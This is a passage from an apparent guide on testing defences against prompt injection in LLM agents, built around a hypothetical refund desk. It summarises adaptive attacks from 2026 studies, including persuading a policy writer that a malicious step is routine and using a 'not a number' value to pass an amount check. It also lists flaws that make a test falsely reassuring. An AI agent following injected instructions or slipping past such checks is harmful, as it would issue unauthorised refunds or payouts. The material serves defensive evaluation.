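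These experiments measured how easily an attacker gains control of an agent's actions, but none involved a chain of agents with different permissions. A determined attacker could also continue well beyond six rounds. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that a more capable automated attacker can reliably trick models that people had considered robust on public benchmarks.

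Software that checks actions has had less adaptive testing. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) attacked Progent with text meant to persuade its policy writer that a malicious step was routine. Progent had reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive version succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is weak evidence that Progent can withstand adaptive attacks, because the researchers, who work for a company that builds agent security tools, used a small model and one attack template. They also suspect that the attack's softer wording made the agent less likely to obey.

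An adaptive attacker at the refund desk would change the sequence of requests as well as the wording. *AGATE* (2026), which describes another defence that tracks where data came from, proposes further tests with changed recipients, used-up permissions, retries and requests split into parts. It also recommends showing the attacker the checks. The shop can give a tester the refund service's source code, the reason for every refusal and a fixed number of days to find a way past the checks. A tester who saw the amount check would soon try "not a number", the value that got past an early version of ScopeGate.

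### Signs of a weak test

The first sign is an attack that fails even with every defence off. In one set of office tasks tested by Narisetty and colleagues, no attack succeeded, even without Progent. The injected text reached the model, but the model didn't follow it and answered the user's question. Those tasks therefore couldn't show whether Progent worked. Ma and colleagues had a similar problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. Without any defence, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time, so every defence they added appeared highly effective.

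A test can also leave out the actions a defence is meant to stop. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt acknowledge that their own runs on the AgentDojo benchmark only read data, and so can't test a defence against harmful writes. At the refund desk, the tester should count how many unsafe requests reached the refund service. If none did, the service's clean record doesn't show that it can block them.

The reasons for refusal also matter. If the service rejected all 48 false refunds because the script had misspelled the tool's name, the test never reached the checks on orders and amounts. Similarly, *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that if a human reviewer rejects the bad requests first, a clean run is evidence about the reviewer, not the agent.

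The easiest mistake to miss is failing to give the script the permission it is supposed to abuse. For example, the tester might give the scripted Intake a new database login but forget to let it insert rows into the queue. Every attack would then fail with a permission error, so the unsafe action rate would be 0%. To catch this, the tester should first confirm that the script can do everything the real Intake can. They should then restore Records' original grants, switch off the other defences and repeat the payout account attack from the original email. If the results still show no unsafe action, the test is broken.
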